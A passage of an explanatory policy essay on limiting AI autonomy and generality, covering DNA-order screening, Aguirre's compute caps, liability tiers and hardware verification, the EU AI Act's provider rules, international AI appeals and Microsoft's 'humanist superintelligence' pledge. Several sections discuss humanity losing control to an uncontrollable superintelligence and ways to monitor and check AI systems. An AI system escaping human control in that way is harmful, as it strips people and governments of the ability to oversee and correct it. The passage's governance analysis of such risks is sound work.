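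DNA screening is the most likely to keep working when someone switches to a different model, because the supplier checks the sequence regardless of which model designed it. It still fails if the customer can find a supplier that doesn't screen. Screeners look for dangerous sequences, so an agent's order for a harmless enzyme goes through even if no person chose it.

A supplier could change that by requiring a named person to confirm each order from an account that software can't use. This check would limit autonomy as well as misuse, whichever model the customer had. If only one supplier did this, its impatient customers would probably go to a competitor, so the requirement would have to apply to all suppliers.

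## Laws, treaties and company pledges to keep systems narrow

Only a government could impose a rule on every DNA supplier or set a general limit on what AI systems may do by themselves. Europe has a binding law that touches on the question. Elsewhere there are mostly proposals, appeals and promises, and Aguirre's proposal is unusually detailed.

### Aguirre's caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything. For AI below that level, he wants them to make it costly to build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (the center of the three-circle diagram).

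The scheme starts by counting computation, which is easier to measure than ability. Companies would report the totals for any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) to train or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Reaching that speed took about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025. Companies could begin with good-faith quarterly estimates, but eventually each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it.

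Governments would then impose two caps, 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A computer running at the maximum speed would take about 116 days to reach the total cap. No trained system had reached that total when Aguirre was writing.

Below the caps, the main pressure would come from liability. A company that built or ran a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, under which a victim has to show only that the system caused the harm. Its executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The company would face only ordinary liability, under which the victim must also show fault, if it proved that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or if it stayed at or below a tenth of the caps. Strict liability would work like the charge on careless firms in the two-firm example, except that a firm could avoid it by building a more limited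 system.

A five-tier licensing system would come later. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
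| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre puts AlphaFold in tier 1 because it is strong in intelligence but neither general nor autonomous, so its developer could train it freely. Aguirre adds that some narrow models deserve a higher tier, such as an expert virology system, even one that only answers questions.

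A program that reads mammograms as well as a radiologist would also be in tier 1. IDx-DR, which screens patients for eye disease without a specialist, probably would be too, because it only gives one of two answers to one kind of photograph. Strong autonomy in this scheme means performing many-step tasks or complex actions without much supervision. Medical regulators would still have to decide whether a patient can do without the specialist.

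A general assistant that calls both models would be in tier 3, because it handles many subjects, often at an expert level, and can act. Adding an approval button wouldn't lower its tier, because the definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can easily modify to work alone. The assistant would be in tier 3 even without the two specialist models, which would stay in tier 1 after being connected to it.

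The specialists' developers might still be liable, though, because liability for a tier 3 system would also be joint and several. A victim could recover the whole sum from any company responsible for the product, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. If an assistant and a protein model together caused $50 million of damage and the assistant's maker was bankrupt, the protein model's developer could owe all $50 million if a court counted it as responsible. This would give the developer a strong reason to control who connects to its model. It might also stop publishing the weights, which would hurt laboratories that want their own copy.

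### What the EU AI Act regulates

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a group of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. None of the bans concerns how broad or independent a system is. Aguirre criticises the Act for this, since it doesn't treat even superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

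A system's legal treatment depends heavily on its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company can therefore influence its obligations through what it writes about its product, as it can under the FDA's rules.

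That works reasonably well for a mammogram reader but badly for a general assistant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) explains that the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality". Their developers must document the models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

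AlphaFold doesn't have that generality. It may fall outside the Act altogether, because the law exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption wouldn't cover a commercial assistant that also drafts contracts, but it could cover a research agent built only for science, and the Act would then do nothing to keep that agent limited to giving advice.

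Diagnostic software gets much stricter treatment. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that this year's amendments did not change that. The device industry had lobbied for a single set of rules under existing medical law. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption after pressure from Germany, while medical devices did not.

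The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their outputs and stop them. Providers must also help users stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to making a product stay advisory, but they don't generally require a person to approve each output, so an agent could comply if it had a competent supervisor who could stop it.

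The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring |
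| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The last two dates come from the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of the update. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and delaying the rules doesn't reduce those demands.

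Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company with an approved mammogram reader will therefore have a reason to add any new features before August 2028 and leave it as it is afterwards.

### Who is responsible for the combination

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a product that connects an AI mammogram reader to a general assistant. The reader's maker intended it only to flag scans for radiologists, but the assistant uses the reader's score and the patient's records to recommend a treatment.

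1. The software company has given the reader a new purpose and sells the product under its own name, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* summary lists rebranding, substantial modification and a change of purpose as the ways this can happen.
2. The reader's original maker is no longer the provider of this version, but it must give the software company the information and technical access it needs. The July amendment added failure to do so to the offences that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.
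3. The assistant's developer remains responsible for the general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of the model and the provider of the system can be different companies, each with its own duties.
4. The hospital is a deployer, a user with lighter duties. If its own staff had joined the two products and changed their purpose, it could have become the provider instead.

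The software company is very unlikely to take over responsibility for the model as well. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. If training took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the modification would have to take more than 2 × 10²⁶. Connecting a mammogram reader takes no training. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) accordingly treats integrators, who build products from existing models, as a separate group from model providers and fine-tuners.

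These rules are fairly clear when a company designs and sells the combination, but they are harder to apply when an assistant chooses a tool from a long list to answer a doctor's question. Nobody has declared a purpose for that combination, which may exist for only a few seconds. Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems are expected to consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems. The maker of the diagnostic reader should therefore plan for hospitals connecting it to an assistant, perhaps by blocking unapproved connections. The assistant's developer can state that the assistant is not intended for diagnosis, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health.

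A provider can also plan from the start to broaden its system. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the first assessment didn't foresee it, so the provider could include several later connections in its original application. An assessor would at least examine them before release, which is better than the provider adding them one at a time with no review.

### Appeals and agreements that bind nobody yet

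In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement is an appeal with no means of enforcement. It also supports innovative AI tools, so the prohibition would not affect AlphaFold or an assistant that calls AlphaFold but falls short of superintelligence.

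Britain wants governments to agree on something more immediate. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
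- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

There is no agreed text yet. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself, which he said "has come a lot closer in recent months". None of the four aims would keep a system narrow, and even a very broad agent could satisfy the first if people could reliably stop it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, so it has no binding version at home either.

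Other G20 statements show that agreement may be hard to reach. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. At an earlier summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact under which people would keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* reports that the United States had already rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralised control" over AI.

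The American and Chinese governments have since endorsed human control in general terms. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Even in writing, a requirement that humans be "involved" would be weak, since people were involved in the decision to strike the school in Minab.

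### Microsoft's pledge

Companies can limit themselves without waiting for governments. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described very capable systems that serve people, stay within limits and tend to specialise in particular problems. He contrasted them with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

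Suleyman's examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The first two are each limited to one domain, but a companion that helps with whatever its user brings up is a general assistant. The medical example is also less narrow than it sounds, because Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, runs on a general model.

Microsoft has since worked on both narrow systems and agents. Within weeks of the original pledge, it introduced Agent 365, which lets companies track their agents and control what they can access. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, an agent it developed with Anthropic to carry out multi-step office work using a customer's emails, calendar and files. In April its AI group released separate models for transcribing speech, generating voices and making images, which are narrow enough to fit the pledge.

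These agents don't strictly break Microsoft's promise, which was about future superintelligence, but they show how little it restrains the rest of the business. Microsoft set no test for when a system has become too broad or too autonomous, and outsiders have no way to enforce one. The access controls in Agent 365 may do more to keep people in charge, because customers can use them today.

### Can a regulator measure breadth and autonomy?

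A legal limit has to be clear enough for a company to know where it lies before it breaks the law. Aguirre admits that it is difficult to draw hard lines around general intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had to use their own judgement to score systems for autonomy and generality, and a company whose product was close to tier 3 would dispute its scores. GPT-Rosalind would be an early test of any legal limit, since OpenAI markets it as a specialist but it shouldn't qualify as narrow.

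Computation gives a clearer boundary, but Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It also becomes less informative as training methods improve. One study that Aguirre cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the computation needed for the most capable models fell at that rate, a system that first required 10²⁷ FLOP would fit under the threshold for lighter liability after about two and a half years, and would need only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, as Aguirre proposes, but lower limits would also cover more ordinary computing.

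Advocates reply that the law already handles vague categories. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities without an exact scale of danger, and regulators sort medical devices into classes. Aguirre would also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that couldn't show its system was narrow would face the stricter rule. This is a good answer for clear cases such as AlphaFold, but companies with borderline products would have to wait for courts to settle what the categories mean while the technology kept changing.

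### Rules for parts and rules for wholes

A company might try to avoid a limit by splitting a system into parts that each comply. Aguirre anticipates this by counting all the computation behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed to it. For example, three models that each took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train are all under the cap, but an output that depends on all three would count as at least 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would be illegal.

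The same tally of training compute barely reflects the combinations that matter most for narrow tools. Suppose an assistant took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a protein model took 10²². Connecting them raises the total by less than 0.002%, although the assistant can now design proteins far better. The tiers would need to cover this case, which they can do only if a regulator examines the connected system as well as each model.

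Another weak point is that the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so that a scientist who bases new work on one model's answer doesn't have to include all the earlier computation. A company could exploit this by paying someone to make trivial edits between two models. An auditor would have to judge whether the edits were significant, which is much the same problem as judging whether human review is real.

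Aguirre's rules would still allow composite systems. If the whole system has some autonomy, Keep the Future Human asks for a guarantee, meaning a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already publish such figures for other safety-critical machines. But they can currently prove properties only of fairly short programs, so a guarantee is more realistic for an assistant's permission list than for its model.

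### Would rivals hold back?

A country that limits its own AI companies may fear that other countries will overtake it. Aguirre's main reply is that no state benefits from building a system it can't control. If humanity loses control to a superintelligence, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party lose control of their countries too. A race between them would decide only which country the superintelligence took over first.

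The strength of this reply depends on how likely a government thinks it is to keep control. Suppose that a state which builds superintelligence and controls it gains 10 while its rival loses 10, and that if it loses control, both lose 100. Let *q* be the chance of keeping control. If the rival is certain to hold back, building is worth

10*q* − 100(1 − *q*),

which is positive only if *q* is above about 91%. At *q* = 50% it is worth −45, so holding back, at 0, is much better.

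If the rival will build anyway, holding back is worth −10*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or −55 at the same odds, while building first is still worth −45. A government that sees a 50% chance of control would therefore hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, and race if it didn't. Aguirre is right that such a race would be bad for both, but pointing this out won't stop it unless each side can check what the other is doing.

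Aguirre would use hardware to check compliance. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. New chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless an authority kept renewing permission. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the limits, and member countries would limit the advanced chips they sell to non-members. The United States could begin with a pause and lift it if other countries refused to follow.

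This is more practical than inspecting software, which anyone can copy. But Aguirre concedes that it would get harder as chips become cheaper, and that people would object to the surveillance. It would also require the United States to accept an international regulator, which its government has opposed.

The claim that states gain nothing applies only to systems that nobody can control. An agent that designs enzymes and orders the DNA for them is useful to the company that runs it and to the country that taxes the company. Neither has a self-interested reason to limit the protein model to giving advice, so the case for that limit has to rest on the harm to other people and on laws that make companies pay for that harm.

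For products like these, a government can do a lot without a treaty. The AI Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so a foreign company can't undercut a European one by selling hospitals an unassessed diagnostic agent. Aguirre thinks enforcement against American companies is weak. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and doesn't cover rivals whose customers are all outside Europe.
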